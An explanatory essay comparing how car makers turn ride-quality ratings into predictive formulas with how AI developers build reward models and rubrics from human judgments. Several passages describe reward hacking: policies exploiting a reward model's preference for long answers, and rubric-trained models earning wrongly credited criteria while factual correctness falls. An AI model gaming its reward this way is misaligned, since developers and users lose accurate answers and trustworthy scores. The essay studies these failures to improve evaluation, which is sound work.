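# What vehicle ride research teaches about training AI on human judgments

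## How car makers and AI developers turn opinions into scores

Ride quality is how the motion and vibration of a vehicle feel to the people in it. Engineers distinguish it from handling, which is how a vehicle responds to steering, braking and throttle. To assess ride quality, car makers drive people over a range of roads and collect their ratings. They also record the motion with sensors, and for decades they have looked for measurements that predict the ratings.

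Developers of AI chatbots do something similar. They show people two answers to the same question, ask which is better, and train a second AI model, called a reward model, to predict the choice. The reward model can then score any answer, and the developers train the chatbot to write answers that score well. Both fields use a proxy, a number that stands in for a human judgment when asking people every time would take too long. Car makers have done this for longer, and much of their literature is about method, such as whom to ask and how far to trust a fitted formula. Applying that literature to text relies on an analogy that has limits.

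### What a ride test measures

Much of what car makers know about ride is unpublished. *Ride analysis tools for passenger cars* (Guastadisegni, De Pinto and colleagues, 2023) is one useful public review. It combines the published literature with its authors' experience, partly at the sports car maker McLaren.

The review splits ride into two bands by frequency. Primary ride, from about 0.5 to 5 Hz (cycles per second), is the car body's slow bouncing, pitching (nose to tail) and rolling (side to side) on its springs. Secondary ride, from about 5 to 25 Hz, comes mostly from the suspension, the wheels and the engine or motor. Engineers call it choppiness up to about 10 Hz, where people tend to feel it in the abdomen, and shake above that, where people feel it more in the calves and thighs. Motion below 0.5 Hz tends to cause motion sickness, and vibration above 25 Hz belongs to the separate field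 of noise and harshness. These limits are conventions, and some studies extend primary ride to 10 Hz and secondary ride to 80 or even 100 Hz.

A fully instrumented test car has accelerometers on each wheel assembly and on the top mount of each suspension unit, and a motion sensor near its centre of mass. It also has accelerometers where the driver's body touches the car, on the seat pad, backrest, footrest and steering wheel. The wheel sensors measure the vibration coming from the road, while the seat pad sensor measures what reaches the driver. Engineers compute metrics from these signals, most commonly the root mean square (RMS) of the acceleration, which is roughly its typical size over the whole test.

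The ratings come from trained drivers (test drivers or development engineers practised in rating vehicles) or from a lay jury of ordinary drivers and passengers. Makers of high-performance cars usually prefer a small expert group. A lay jury has to be larger because its ratings vary more. In the more careful tests, raters score separate attributes instead of giving a single score for comfort. One such attribute is pitch control, which is how well the car resists rocking between nose and tail on an uneven road. Each driver performs a manoeuvre with the car in its standard setting, scores the car, and repeats the manoeuvre with other settings or other cars.

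### From ratings to a formula

Guastadisegni and colleagues describe four phases for getting from these two sets of data to a prediction.

The engineers first gather ratings and measurements for several cars, or for several suspension settings of one car. Both must come from the same tests, since a rating given on one road and an acceleration measured on another would describe different events.

Next they use earlier experience to pair each attribute with the metrics most likely to influence it. For example, they pair pitch control with pitch acceleration, and the sense of bounce with the vertical acceleration of the body. The review presents this as a way to save work. It also reduces the number of false matches, because anyone who tries dozens of metrics against a dozen attributes will find some matches by luck.

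In the third phase, correlation, the engineers compute a coefficient between −1 and 1 for how closely the rating and the metric move together. The review calls a magnitude above about 0.8 strong and treats anything below 0.5 as no correlation. It takes these cut-offs from a master's dissertation on suspension tuning, so they are better read as rules of thumb than as a statistical standard.

Where the correlation is good enough, the engineers fit a regression, usually a straight line:

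y = a + bx

Here x is the metric and y is the predicted rating. The fitting procedure picks a and b to minimize the sum of the squared gaps between the line and the real ratings. When higher ratings are better, b is normally negative for a vibration metric, because more shaking lowers the rating. Engineers can then predict the rating of a new design from x alone, which they can get from a simulation.

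That last point is why firms want the formula. It lets them reject a suspension layout that customers would dislike before anyone builds the car, and it can shorten or even replace the final round of ratings. *Theory Behind a Novel Method for the Quantification of Subjective Ride Comfort* (2025) gives the same reason: engineers can compare concepts early, without physical prototypes. It adds that the formulas usually come from studies in real vehicles, where engineers can build only a limited number of variants and cannot fully control outside conditions. *Correlation of Vertical Acceleration and Human Comfort in a Passenger Car* described its purpose as a step away from the industry's reliance on "seat of the pants" analysis.

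In *Research on Subjective Rating Prediction Method for Ride Comfort with Learning*, Akai, Ichimaru and Hirao (2020) used a deep neural network instead of a straight line to turn measured vehicle motion into the rating an expert driver would give. They report fairly precise predictions on data kept out of training. Of the automotive methods described here, this one is the most similar to a reward model.

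### What a reward model is

A large language model first learns to continue text by training on a vast collection of human writing. This makes it fluent, but it will reproduce bad writing as readily as good. Most developers therefore add a stage called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) divides the simplest version into four steps. First, people rank several outputs. Second, if more than one person judged the same output, the developers combine the judgments. Third, they use the result to build a reward model that can score any output. Fourth, they adjust the language model to make high-scoring outputs more likely.

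The reward model is usually a language model altered to output a single number instead of the next word. Its training data consists of pairs of answers, each marked with the one a human chose, and training adjusts the model's internal settings until the preferred answers tend to get the higher number. The standard way to do this is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula that turns comparisons into scores. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports that reward models are now a normal part of chatbot training.

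The AI model under training is called the policy. It writes answers to a set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm shifts the policy towards answers that scored well. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) defines the goal as a high expected score minus a penalty for drifting from the model that training started with. There are far too many possible prompts and answers to compute the expected score exactly, so developers estimate it from samples.

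Two cases show how far the steps match. The ride case is a road test by Ghanwat and colleagues, reported in *Ride and Comfort Measurements*, whose results Guastadisegni and colleagues reproduce. The chatbot case is *HelpSteer3-Preference*, in which Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) at the chip maker Nvidia published a large set of human judgments and the models they trained on it.

| Step | Ride: *Ride and Comfort Measurements* | Chatbot: Wang and colleagues |
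|---|---|---|
| Things to judge | Two vehicles, each empty and loaded, on a 50 km road drive | Pairs of answers, written by 17 language models to real users' prompts |
| Human judgment | A score for each attribute, such as bounce control | Which answer is better and by how much, from three to five people per pair |
| Input to the prediction | RMS acceleration at the seat pad or of the body | The full text of the conversation and the answer |
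| Fitted model | A straight line | A language model with 70 billion parameters |
| Use | Predicting how a rating will change with the metric | Training a policy |

The ride test was much smaller than Wang and colleagues' study, covering only four conditions (two vehicles, two loads). Its straight-line fits explain more than 90% of the variation in the ratings, but if each condition supplied one point, an irrelevant metric would fit that well by chance about one time in twenty. Wang and colleagues had 40,476 samples from more than 6,400 people. They kept the three judgments per pair that agreed best, dropped pairs on which even those three were far apart, and averaged the judgments for the remaining pairs.

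They then used one of their reward models to train a policy. The policy's score rose from 8.29 to 9.24 on MT Bench, a set of 80 test conversations, and from 62.4 to 87.0 on a harder test called Arena Hard. Another language model, GPT-4 Turbo, graded the MT Bench answers, so the scores on that test are themselves a proxy for human judgment.

### A rater can be wrong about the facts

Passengers are the best authority on whether a seat's shaking makes them uncomfortable, even if an engineer shows that the seat hardly moved. A rater who approves a chatbot's answer about a drug dose doesn't have that authority, because whether the dose is right doesn't depend on the rater's opinion.

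According to Coyne, a rater can supply evidence about a fact or about what a community believes or prefers. Evidence about facts requires credentials such as expertise or first-hand knowledge, while a poll of preferences needs only a representative sample. Coyne also describes raters who have political authority to decide how a system should behave because they represent the public. A passenger's authority comes instead from being the only person who can feel the discomfort.

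A passenger can report a shaking seat without outside help, but someone rating an AI's answer may need help to tell whether a claim is true or code works. Builders of preference data already account for this difference. Wang and colleagues encouraged their raters to check claims on the internet. Liu and colleagues required raters to use a search engine for fact-checking tasks and had them get the code run for programming tasks.

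Still, the two fields overlap more than the drug example suggests. Plenty of questions to a chatbot have no right answer; the technical publisher Manning uses "Which poem is better?" to explain why developers need human feedback at all. And trained drivers often rate on behalf of somebody else. Guastadisegni and colleagues say that expert juries should know what the target customer expects, and a driver who predicts other people's comfort can be mistaken, much like a rater who judges a fact. Customers can misjudge the car too. A column in Automotive Testing Technology International tells of a customer who complained that a new car accelerated less strongly than the old one, and then turned out never to have used full throttle. (That is a story about performance, not ride.)

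*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that people who rate routine answers and stock greetings may have no real preference to report. Its analysis of PRISM, a large survey of chatbot users, found that identical content received ratings across the entire scale.

What people want from a truthful AI is partly a matter of taste. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) examines what 1,500 PRISM participants in 75 countries wrote about how an AI should behave. Truthfulness was the most common request, at 49%, but some participants meant claims backed by sources, some meant expert opinion, and some wanted unpopular views as well. Methods from ride research should therefore carry over most easily to questions of tone and style, where raters report their own reactions. Developers need some check besides the rater for questions of fact.

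### Text has no agreed measurements

Ride reaches a passenger through a few physical signals. Cercola, Lomuscio and colleagues (2025), in *Regularized GLISp for sensor-guided human-in-the-loop optimization*, name vertical acceleration and pitch rate as examples, and most of the pairings in the review by Guastadisegni and colleagues use some form of acceleration. Engineers know where to put the sensors, but *Ride and Comfort Measurements* reports that ratings and measurements often contradict each other, which leaves them unsure what to change.

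No comparable list exists for text. Where a program can check the answer, as with a maths problem or code that must pass a test, developers can use a rule to reward correct answers. Liu and colleagues argue that simple rules often cannot capture more complex preferences. A reward model therefore receives the whole text and forms its own features during training. This removes the pairing phase of the ride workflow, because no engineer decides in advance which property of an answer should predict the rating. The network of Akai and colleagues is similarly flexible, but an engineer still chose the physical quantities it takes as inputs.

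*What Do Learned Models Measure?* (2026) treats learned models as measuring instruments. Temperature is defined independently of any particular thermometer, but when a model learns to measure something from data, several different functions can be acceptable, with no independent definition to choose between them. Some researchers try to work out after training which features a reward model relies on. In *SEAL*, Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues propose feature imprint, a measure of how strongly a reward model responds to particular features of text. In *Preference learning in shades of gray*, Oprea and Bâra (2026) instead feed explicit features to the reward model alongside the text, which is closer to what a ride engineer does.

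### Training pushes on the score

After a jury rates a car, engineers change a few settings at a time and somebody drives it again. A policy, by contrast, changes throughout its training, and every change favours answers that scored well, whatever the reason. If the reward model scores some habit too highly, training will tend to strengthen that habit. The effect is much the same as if the policy were deliberately searching for weaknesses in the reward model.

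Wang and colleagues measured one such weakness. When both answers were short, their English-language reward model preferred the correct one 84.6% of the time, but when the incorrect answer was long, the figure fell to 59.8%. A second reward model, which they had trained on other languages, fell only from 84.7% to 78.3%. Yet the policy trained with this second model scored only 69.8 on Arena Hard, against 87.0 for the policy trained with the English model. Part of that gap could come from longer answers, if the test also favours length, but the scores alone are not enough to tell. RLHF Book's *Lecture 8* explains more generally that developers train a reward model to predict preferences, which is a different task from producing a good policy. For this reason, some researchers test the result with evaluators that played no part in the training, as *Manifold Drift in Flow Preference Optimization*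 (2026) does for image generators.

A ride formula that is safe for comparing two prototypes may be unsafe once software tunes the car to maximise it, because the danger comes from the optimiser. In *Preference-Adaptive Control in Autonomous Driving* (2026), a self-driving controller learned the preferences of simulated passengers. One of them, "Alice", gave feedback that favoured speed. For the version of Alice least prone to motion sickness, the controller raised the average speed from 17.34 to 18.81 metres per second, and the sickness score rose from 0.244 to 0.388. The controller maximised a smooth weighted sum with no hard limit on sickness, and the paper reports that this became a problem when Alice was highly prone to it.

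### Whether anyone has tested the transfer

No published study appears to have directly tested whether lessons from ride evaluation improve reward models. Researchers could test this by collecting human judgments of chatbot answers with and without one practice from the car industry, then comparing the resulting reward models on new answers.

The closest work applies preference learning to cars, rather than lessons from cars to preference learning. Catenaro, Dubbini and colleagues (2023), in *Active Preference Learning for Vehicle Suspensions Calibration*, tuned a suspension from users' preferences and only afterwards learned an index of vertical acceleration and pitch rate from the data. *Neuro-Cognitive Reward Modeling for Human-Centered Autonomous Vehicle Control* (2026) extends RLHF from chatbots to driving, using models of brain activity. Cercola and colleagues added sensor data to a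 preference-learning method and found better suspension settings in fewer comparisons, but both the car and the user were simulated. A formula generated the user's preferences, and the researchers gave their method a formula of the same form to start from, so the result is little evidence of how the method would work with real passengers.

AI research unrelated to cars offers some evidence on individual practices. Liu and colleagues compared versions of their data pipeline and credited part of its success to a strict written protocol for raters. Ride engineers similarly brief drivers before a test, explaining the rules, the rating scale and each attribute.

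## Deciding what to ask raters about

Some ride studies ask drivers only whether the car feels comfortable. The answer is of little use to an engineer, because two cars can get the same score for different reasons. One may rock front to back while the other has a floor that shakes, and these problems need different repairs.

A single score also tends to correlate less well with measurements. Pitch acceleration might predict a driver's rating of pitching very well but predict the overall comfort rating badly, because shaking and jolts also affect overall comfort. Guastadisegni and colleagues therefore require a separate score for each attribute when correlating ratings with measurements.

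### Ride attributes and the roads that provoke them

A driver can only rate a motion that the road produces. The table lists the main attributes in the review, with the roads and metrics earlier studies used for each.

| Attribute | What the driver judges | Road | Metric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pitch control | Rocking between nose and tail | Uneven roads with gentle undulations | RMS pitch acceleration |
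| Vertical ride control | Up-and-down motion of the body | Bumpy roads with long waves | RMS vertical acceleration of the body |
| Road copying | How well the car limits side-to-side roll | Bumpy roads with long waves | RMS roll acceleration |
| Choppiness | Vibration at about 5 to 10 Hz | Flat roads, such as cement at 60 to 80 km/h | RMS vertical acceleration at the seat |
| Shake | Vibration at about 10 to 25 Hz | Surfaces with many small cracks or joins | RMS vertical acceleration at the seat |
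| Small impact response | The jolt from an obstacle under 15 mm | Bump or cleat | Seat acceleration: peak-to-peak on a bump, RMS on a cleat |
| Large impact response | The jolt from an obstacle over 15 mm | Bump or cleat | The same as for small impacts |
| Disturbance dissipation | How quickly the motion dies away after an obstacle | Cleat | Settling time and RMS of the vertical tyre force |

A cleat is a straight bar laid across a flat road. Peak-to-peak acceleration is the difference between the highest and lowest readings. It suits a single jolt because an RMS value can understate the jolt by averaging it with the smooth road on either side.

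Choppiness and shake are measured with the same metric, so they are distinguished only by the road and the frequency. In the road test by Ghanwat and colleagues, ratings of bounce, choppiness and shake all followed RMS vertical acceleration at the seat pad. The test had only four conditions, so it is hard to tell whether the drivers felt three different things or one.

Each company has its own names for ride attributes, and Guastadisegni and colleagues note that different definitions in the literature often describe the same attribute. Similar names can also refer to different attributes, as in their own list, where "choppiness" is one attribute and "choppy vibration" is another name for shake.

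A narrow definition can prevent this kind of confusion. For their master's thesis at Volvo, *Evaluation of Head Toss Based on Sensor Data Collected from a Car* (2021), Brokelind and Thörneby studied a single attribute, head toss, which they defined as a jerk of the head out of time with the torso. It usually follows a sudden roll of the car. Earlier experiments had placed it between 2 and 8 Hz, because below 2 Hz the head and torso move together and above 8 Hz the head's lag absorbs the motion. They could therefore use the definition to decide which roads to drive and which frequencies to look for, and they rated each head toss from 1 to 9. They also warn that naming an attribute can change it, since a passenger who expects a jolt to the head may stiffen the neck.

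### Repeated and unanswered questions

Adding questions doesn't always add information. For example, in a joint project on handling rather than ride by the University of Leeds and the Motor Industry Research Association (MIRA), eight trained drivers compared a prototype saloon in 16 configurations with a reference car. The questionnaire had 49 questions in seven groups, such as steady cornering, sudden braking in a turn and avoiding an obstacle.

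Ash (2002), in *Correlation of Subjective and Objective Handling of Vehicle Behaviour*, later checked whether some questions repeated others. Ash correlated each driver's answers to every pair of questions across the configurations (1,176 pairs) and considered two questions too closely related to use together if their correlation was above 0.80. For most drivers, the answers to the questions on obstacle avoidance and on the response to a steering impulse were closely related. Ash concluded that some of these questions were redundant and that both groups could be shorter.

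Some overlaps between other groups made sense. For example, at least four drivers gave similar ratings to body roll in a steady corner and body roll on turning into one. Others were odd. One driver's ratings of how easily the car held its line in a steady corner matched their ratings of wheel lock-up under braking. The overlaps also varied from driver to driver, and the eight drivers agreed surprisingly little with one another, so a question that is redundant for one rater may still be informative for another.

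Missing answers produced many of the false matches. Two drivers rated the double lane change in only three configurations, and their answers seemed to match those to questions from several other groups. With so few answers, chance alone would produce such matches. If two sets of answers are unrelated and roughly follow a bell curve, a correlation stronger than 0.8 in either direction will appear about 41% of the time with three answers and 20% of the time with four, but less than 0.1% of the time with all 16. A question with three answers would therefore seem to match about 20 of the other 48 by chance.

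Better forms can reduce the gaps. Gil Gómez, Vestlund and colleagues (2016), in *Improving Subjective Assessment of Vehicle Dynamics Evaluations by means of Computer-Tablets*, compared a tablet questionnaire for steering feel, handling and ride with pen and paper. Drivers completed more of the tablet version and made fewer errors, though they found paper more usable in some ways. But requiring a rating for every question would go too far. The Leeds/MIRA drivers could answer "don't know", because a driver who has to guess adds random ratings to the data.

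Gil Gómez also used two methods to find the key questions about steering and handling. The first was to correlate the ratings with each other, which shows where one question could stand for several. The second was to turn drivers' comments into word clouds, pictures in which the most common words appear largest. *iCOMSA* (Nybacka, Backer and Drugge, 2017), the final report of the Swedish project that included this work, used word clouds to summarise what expert drivers said about each vehicle. Unlike correlations between existing questions, comments can reveal a quality that the questionnaire left out. But a word cloud only counts words, so a serious fault that one driver mentions once will look small.

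Correlated answers don't prove that two questions mean the same thing. If every suspension change that reduced roll also reduced bounce, ratings of the two would move together even if drivers could tell them apart. A driver who likes a car may also rate it higher on every question, which psychologists call the halo effect. It is safer to drop a question only after it has stayed redundant across a varied set of cars.

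### Written criteria for AI answers

Preference data for reward models often comes from the equivalent of the single comfort question, as it did in Wang and colleagues' study. The alternative is a rubric, a list of written criteria that a judge, usually another language model, marks as met or not met. The answer's score is the share of criteria it meets. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) gives a reason for using rubrics much like the ride engineers' reason: a single score doesn't show why an answer received it or support a detailed diagnosis.

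Ride attributes stay the same from car to car, whereas many rubrics apply to only one prompt. A training set may therefore need thousands of rubrics, and good criteria are hard to write. Jin, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Omni-Reward*, had three doctoral students in computer science write criteria in their own words for prompts involving text, images, video, audio and 3D objects. Although the students had detailed guidelines, the researchers discarded 23% of the instances because the criteria were invalid, then another 15% because the annotators' preferences conflicted.

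Rubrics can work as training targets. *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier studies in which policies trained on rubrics followed instructions better than policies trained with ordinary reward models, and did better in medicine and science than policies trained on overall ratings. The training experiment in *Autorubric* (2026) used 402 prompts, each with about seven yes-or-no criteria curated by experts, and set aside a fifth for validation. After training, 30 of the 81 validation answers met every criterion, up from 21, and the answers were a third shorter. Style, phrasing and format improved most, while some criteria about content and facts remained unmet.

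The wording of the criteria matters more once a policy trains on them. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on about 12,500 medical prompts and, in separate runs, about 19,800 science prompts, each with its own rubric. Either a weak or a strong language model judged the answers, and three leading models checked its marks. In the medical run with the weak judge, the share of newly credited criteria that all three checkers rejected rose from 39% to 65%. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 21%.

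In about a third of the 53,447 wrongly credited cases, the criterion required two things and the answer supplied only one. Splitting those criteria in two would avoid that error. *GIM* (2026), a benchmark for language models, calls for each criterion to test one thing and be scored independently of the others. A judge can also consider one criterion at a time to avoid halo effects, as in the main tests of *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026).

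Splitting criteria makes the list longer, though, and leaves more room for overlap. *Prosa* (Malaquias, 2026) describes Recursive Rubric Decomposition, a method that splits coarse criteria into finer ones and then removes any that overlap or conflict.

### Counting one quality twice

Suppose a rubric for a question about a painkiller has three criteria of equal weight:

- The answer gives the correct dose.
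- The answer advises the user to see a doctor.
- The answer recommends professional medical advice.

The last two are nearly identical, so almost any answer that meets one will meet the other. Let d be 1 if the dose is correct and 0 if not, and let m be 1 if the answer refers the user to a doctor and 0 if not. The score is then:

score = (d + m + m) / 3 = (d + 2m) / 3

The referral is worth two thirds of the score and the dose one third. An answer with a wrong dose and a referral scores 0.67, while one with the right dose and no referral scores 0.33. If the developers deleted one of the duplicates, both answers would score 0.5. That would still be too high for an answer with a wrong dose, but at least somebody would have chosen the weights.

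The duplicate affects the differences in score between answers even more, because variance depends on the square of each weight. If the two qualities vary equally and independently, the referral accounts for four fifths of the variance in the score (2² out of 2² + 1²). Adding a referral would also raise the score of a policy in training twice as much as correcting the dose, and it is easier to do.

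Real systems use this kind of average. *RubricArmor* (2026) weights every criterion equally and sets the reward to the fraction of criteria the answer meets. *Not All Criteria Matter* (2026) describes one case in which overlapping criteria credited the same recommendation repeatedly, so the worse answer scored higher, and another in which several minor points of style outweighed factual correctness.

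*The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (2026) suggests checking a criterion by removing it and seeing whether anything changes except the points. It also warns against removing criteria that are merely related. For instance, code has to compile before it can pass its tests, but the two criteria measure different things.

*MatrixReward* (2026) automates part of the job by giving less weight to criteria whose results correlate across the policy's current answers. This has the same weakness as correlating drivers' ratings. In *Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work* (2026), each of five criteria added information about whether to accept the work, even though the correlations between them (0.45 to 0.74 over 210 attempts) suggested only two or three underlying qualities.

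Another approach is to drop some criteria at random during training, so that the policy cannot rely on any one of them. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) points out that this does not work for duplicate criteria unless they are dropped together. If each criterion has a 30% chance of being dropped independently, two duplicates will both be absent only 9% of the time.

*Many Voices, One Reward* (2026) keeps overlapping criteria. It generates criteria from several roles and deletes only exact duplicates, on the grounds that a point several roles raise independently may be important. Such repetition is reasonable evidence of importance, but it is a crude way to set a point's weight, because the weight then depends on how many versions happen to survive. Developers could instead merge the versions and deliberately give the merged criterion more weight.

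They can also avoid adding the criteria up. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) examines grouped criteria, where an answer earns credit only if it meets every criterion in the group. A duplicate inside such a group does no harm, because meeting one copy means meeting the other. In *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026), Franzone, Noël and colleagues instead compared answers to legal questions using a fixed order of priority. When the supplied documents contained the evidence, they checked, in order, whether the model had attempted an answer, whether the documents supported it, whether it was correct, and whether it was complete. The first check on which two answers differed decided the preference. Nothing counts twice under this rule, but a small difference high in the order outranks any difference below it.

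*Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (Yazdani, Souri and colleagues, 2026) uses a method from exam design that treats the pattern of met and unmet criteria as evidence about one underlying quality. Across four sets of criteria, the resulting policy scored an average of 1.7 points higher than one trained with a standard algorithm. Standard versions of item response theory assume that criteria are independent once the underlying quality is known, so near-duplicate criteria can still distort the result.

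### What a list leaves out

Removing duplicates doesn't help with a quality that the rubric omits. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the medical model they had trained with the strong judge to the original model. The three leading models preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they judged with the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they judged without it. On seven-point scales, completeness had improved by 1.07, but factual correctness had fallen by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

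The rubrics help explain this. About 90% of their weight rewarded answers for including particular content, and less than 9% went to checking that claims were true or that unwanted content was absent. It is far easier to list the facts an answer should include than all the ways it could mislead or ramble. The link is only a correlation, though, and all the judges were language models.

The main argument for a single overall judgment is that it can take in qualities that no list names. Yang and colleagues tested this with 51 lawyers and 30 legal tasks. They had a language model write answers that were meant to be excellent, good or intermediate. For some tasks, each lawyer scored the answers against a rubric written by legal experts. For others, the lawyer chose the better of two answers. The choices matched the intended order much more closely than the rubric scores did, with a mean rank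 correlation of 0.908 against 0.150. They were also faster, taking a median of 1.9 minutes instead of 4.7. The gap in accuracy was smaller for individual judgments. The better answer was favoured by 66.9% of choices and 54.2% of rubric scores, where guessing would give 50%.

Two features of the experiment weaken the case. The better answers were usually longer. When the researchers reversed which answer was longer, they estimated that length was associated with about 66% of the lawyers' preference above chance. Length may be part of quality in legal work, so this isn't necessarily a bias. The lawyers who made overall judgments also compared two answers instead of scoring one, which could have helped them regardless of the rubric.

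The rubrics themselves may not have captured the differences between the answers. About three quarters of the comparisons on individual criteria were ties, so most criteria did not separate the levels. Yang and colleagues also argue that rubrics remain useful because, unlike an overall preference, they allow people to explain why one answer is better and to audit the result.

Results for AI judges are mixed as well. *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels* (2026) compared judges that broke an answer into separate claims with judges that used a rubric to assess it as a whole. On one set of questions, whole-answer judging was 7 to 16 percentage points more accurate for all four models, mainly because it handled partly supported answers better. On another set, judging claims separately did at least as well.

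Developers can add a missing quality to the list, but they have to notice the omission first, and they can't detect it from the rubric score. *Eat Your Precision* (2026) accounts for padding and errors by dividing each answer into small units and measuring what fraction are both necessary and correct. It combines that fraction with the rubric score, so padding lowers the combined score.

Ride engineers allow for such surprises. The questionnaire that Guastadisegni and colleagues reproduce ends with a page for further comments, and drivers discuss their scores with the engineers after the test. Developers of reward models could similarly ask raters for an overall preference as well as ratings on each criterion, then read the answers where the overall preference and the ratings disagree.

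## Choosing raters and checking that they agree

People give different answers even to a well-chosen question. Guastadisegni and colleagues advise car makers to use either a small jury of experts who know the target customer or a larger lay jury. Their advice draws on J1441, a standard from the engineering society SAE International.

In the current revision, *Subjective Rating Scale for Vehicle Ride and Handling* (2024), SAE International states that a rating is valid only for the manoeuvre, the state of the car, and the road and weather on the day. It also warns that the scale may not suit some groups of drivers and market segments. A score therefore depends on who the raters are as well as on the car.

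### Expert and lay drivers

Most of the published argument about who should rate cars concerns handling, and Ash reviews it. The main reason to use trained drivers is that they concentrate on how the car behaves, whereas its looks may influence other people. Rating a car also takes mental effort, and an ordinary driver who is busy with a demanding manoeuvre has less attention left for subtle differences. This second reason matters less for ride, because a passenger can rate it without driving.

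Matsushita, one of the researchers Ash cites, objected that trained drivers can be excellent assessors and still prefer different cars from other people. For example, a test driver might describe very quick steering accurately and give it a high score, while the car's buyers find it twitchy.

An early study by Weir and DiMarco seems to support Matsushita, but it compared sixteen ordinary drivers with only one expert, who drove under different conditions. When they rated the cars, the expert preferred a more responsive one than the others did. Ash says the different conditions rule out a direct comparison. Even under identical conditions, one expert would be too few to show whether the preference came from training or personal taste.

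Ash still recommends trained drivers because the industry accepts that they represent customers and because they sign off new cars. The second reason is sound if the aim is to predict the sign-off. Predicting what buyers will like requires checking that the drivers do represent them, and the check may have to be repeated later because tastes can change. Weir and DiMarco's ratings, for example, came from American cars of the 1970s, and Ash doubts that drivers still want the same things.

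Other researchers used raters from the public or from both groups. In *Modeling of Human Response From Vehicle Performance Characteristics Using Artificial Neural Networks*, Moon, Osborne and colleagues (2002) set out to predict the general public's opinion of handling, using ratings from people who drove each vehicle at a winter driving school. In *Objective and Subjective Evaluation of Vehicle Vibrations*, Vaculín, Valášek and colleagues (2008) had both test persons and professional test drivers rate the ride of cars from several makers on a circuit that ranged from country road to motorway. This design avoids the flaw in Weir and DiMarco's study, because when both groups rate the same cars on the same roads, a consistent difference between them probably comes from the raters.

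### How many raters a jury needs

Suppose trained drivers' ratings of one car have a standard deviation of 1 point, which means that they typically fall about 1 point from their average. Suppose ordinary drivers' ratings have a standard deviation of 2 points. (These numbers are only for illustration.) If the raters judge independently, the uncertainty in a jury's average, called the standard error, is:

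standard error = s / √n

Here s is the standard deviation and n is the number of raters. For four experts, s/√n is 1/√4 = 0.5 points, and for sixteen lay raters it is 2/√16 = 0.5 points. The two juries are equally precise, so the choice between them could be based on cost. In general, twice the spread requires four times as many raters for the same precision.

This only covers errors that vary from one rater to the next. If every rater leans the same way by an amount b, the average leans that way too, however many people are on the jury. The typical error is then:

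typical error = √(b² + s²/n)

The table adds a shared bias to the expert jury's ratings, as if trained drivers rated a firm car 0.8 points higher than its buyers do.

| Jury | Standard deviation | Shared bias | Standard error | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 experts | 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 16 lay raters | 2 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 4 experts | 1 | 0.8 | 0.50 | 0.94 |
| 100 experts | 1 | 0.8 | 0.10 | 0.81 |

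Adding 96 experts makes the jury five times as precise but reduces its typical error by only about 15%, because adding experts doesn't reduce the bias they share. Sixteen lay raters without that bias would have a smaller typical error than the hundred experts.

Lay raters can also share a bias. Guastadisegni and colleagues cite a study of ride comfort by Mansfield and Whiting-Lewis that covered 1,203 drivers. If that many people rated one car and their scores had a standard deviation of 2 points, the standard error of the average would be only about 0.06 points. But if they all liked the car's styling and scored its ride higher because of it, the average would still be too high.

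A bias shared by the experts does harm when it favours some cars over others, as a liking for firm suspension does. Scoring every car 0.8 points too low does no harm, because the cars stay in the same order and a line fitted to the ratings keeps the same slope.

### How little eight trained drivers agreed

The Leeds/MIRA handling project provides unusually detailed evidence on agreement between experts. Chen, who carried out the original study, created 16 configurations of a car by setting each of eight suspension, body and tyre characteristics to one of two values. The eight drivers were all development engineers trained in vehicle testing. They rated configurations on 49 questions, using a scale from 1 (worse than the reference car) to 7 (better), with 4 meaning the same.

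Ash compared the drivers' answers one question at a time. Eight drivers make 28 pairs, which gave 1,372 comparisons across all the questions. For each one, Ash calculated R², the square of the correlation between the two drivers' ratings across the configurations. An R² of 1 means a perfect straight-line relationship, and 0 means none. Ash had expected a lot of similarity but found little, and no clear trend held across the drivers.

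R² can be high even when two drivers disagree. If one driver always scored one point higher than a colleague, their R² would still be perfect. Squaring also removes the sign of the correlation, so two drivers with exactly opposite tastes would count as similar. So neither harsh marking nor opposite tastes can explain the result.

There are several other possible explanations. The drivers chose their own manoeuvres, as test drivers normally do, so two answers to the same question may have described different events. Ash accepts that drivers may also base their answers on different sensations. On some questions the configurations may have felt much alike, which would leave mostly random variation, although Chen's measurements showed that the configurations covered a wide range of handling. Some drivers may also have been inconsistent. Ash's analysis used no repeat ratings, so it cannot show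 how much each explanation contributed.

Even when individuals agree poorly, their average can be useful. If their differences are random, a standard result called the Spearman–Brown formula predicts how closely the average of k drivers would correlate with the average of another k drivers like them:

R = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

Here r is the typical correlation between two individual drivers. If r were only 0.2, the averages of two eight-driver juries would correlate at 1.6/2.4, or about 0.67. Chen's analysis of the ratings is consistent with this. Chen fitted a separate formula for each driver and question, then averaged each metric's effect over all the formulas. Several metrics had effects of consistent size and direction across the drivers. Most of them described how the car responded to changes in steering rather than how it behaved in a steady corner.

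### Whether Ash should have kept every driver

Ash judged each driver's answers to be internally consistent and so kept all eight drivers' ratings. Drivers seldom gave matching answers to unrelated questions, which Ash took as a sign of good data.

The check would catch a driver who gave similar scores to everything, but it would miss one who guessed. With 16 random ratings per question, the answers to two questions would correlate more strongly than 0.8, in either direction, only about once in 5,000 times. A driver who answered at random would therefore usually produce no false matches across all 1,176 pairs of questions, and would look more reliable than the real drivers.

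A better argument for keeping everyone was that nobody knew which drivers were right, so removing those who disagreed with the rest would have made the jury look more reliable without making it more accurate. Chen also used a separate formula for each driver, so one unusual driver couldn't distort the results for another.

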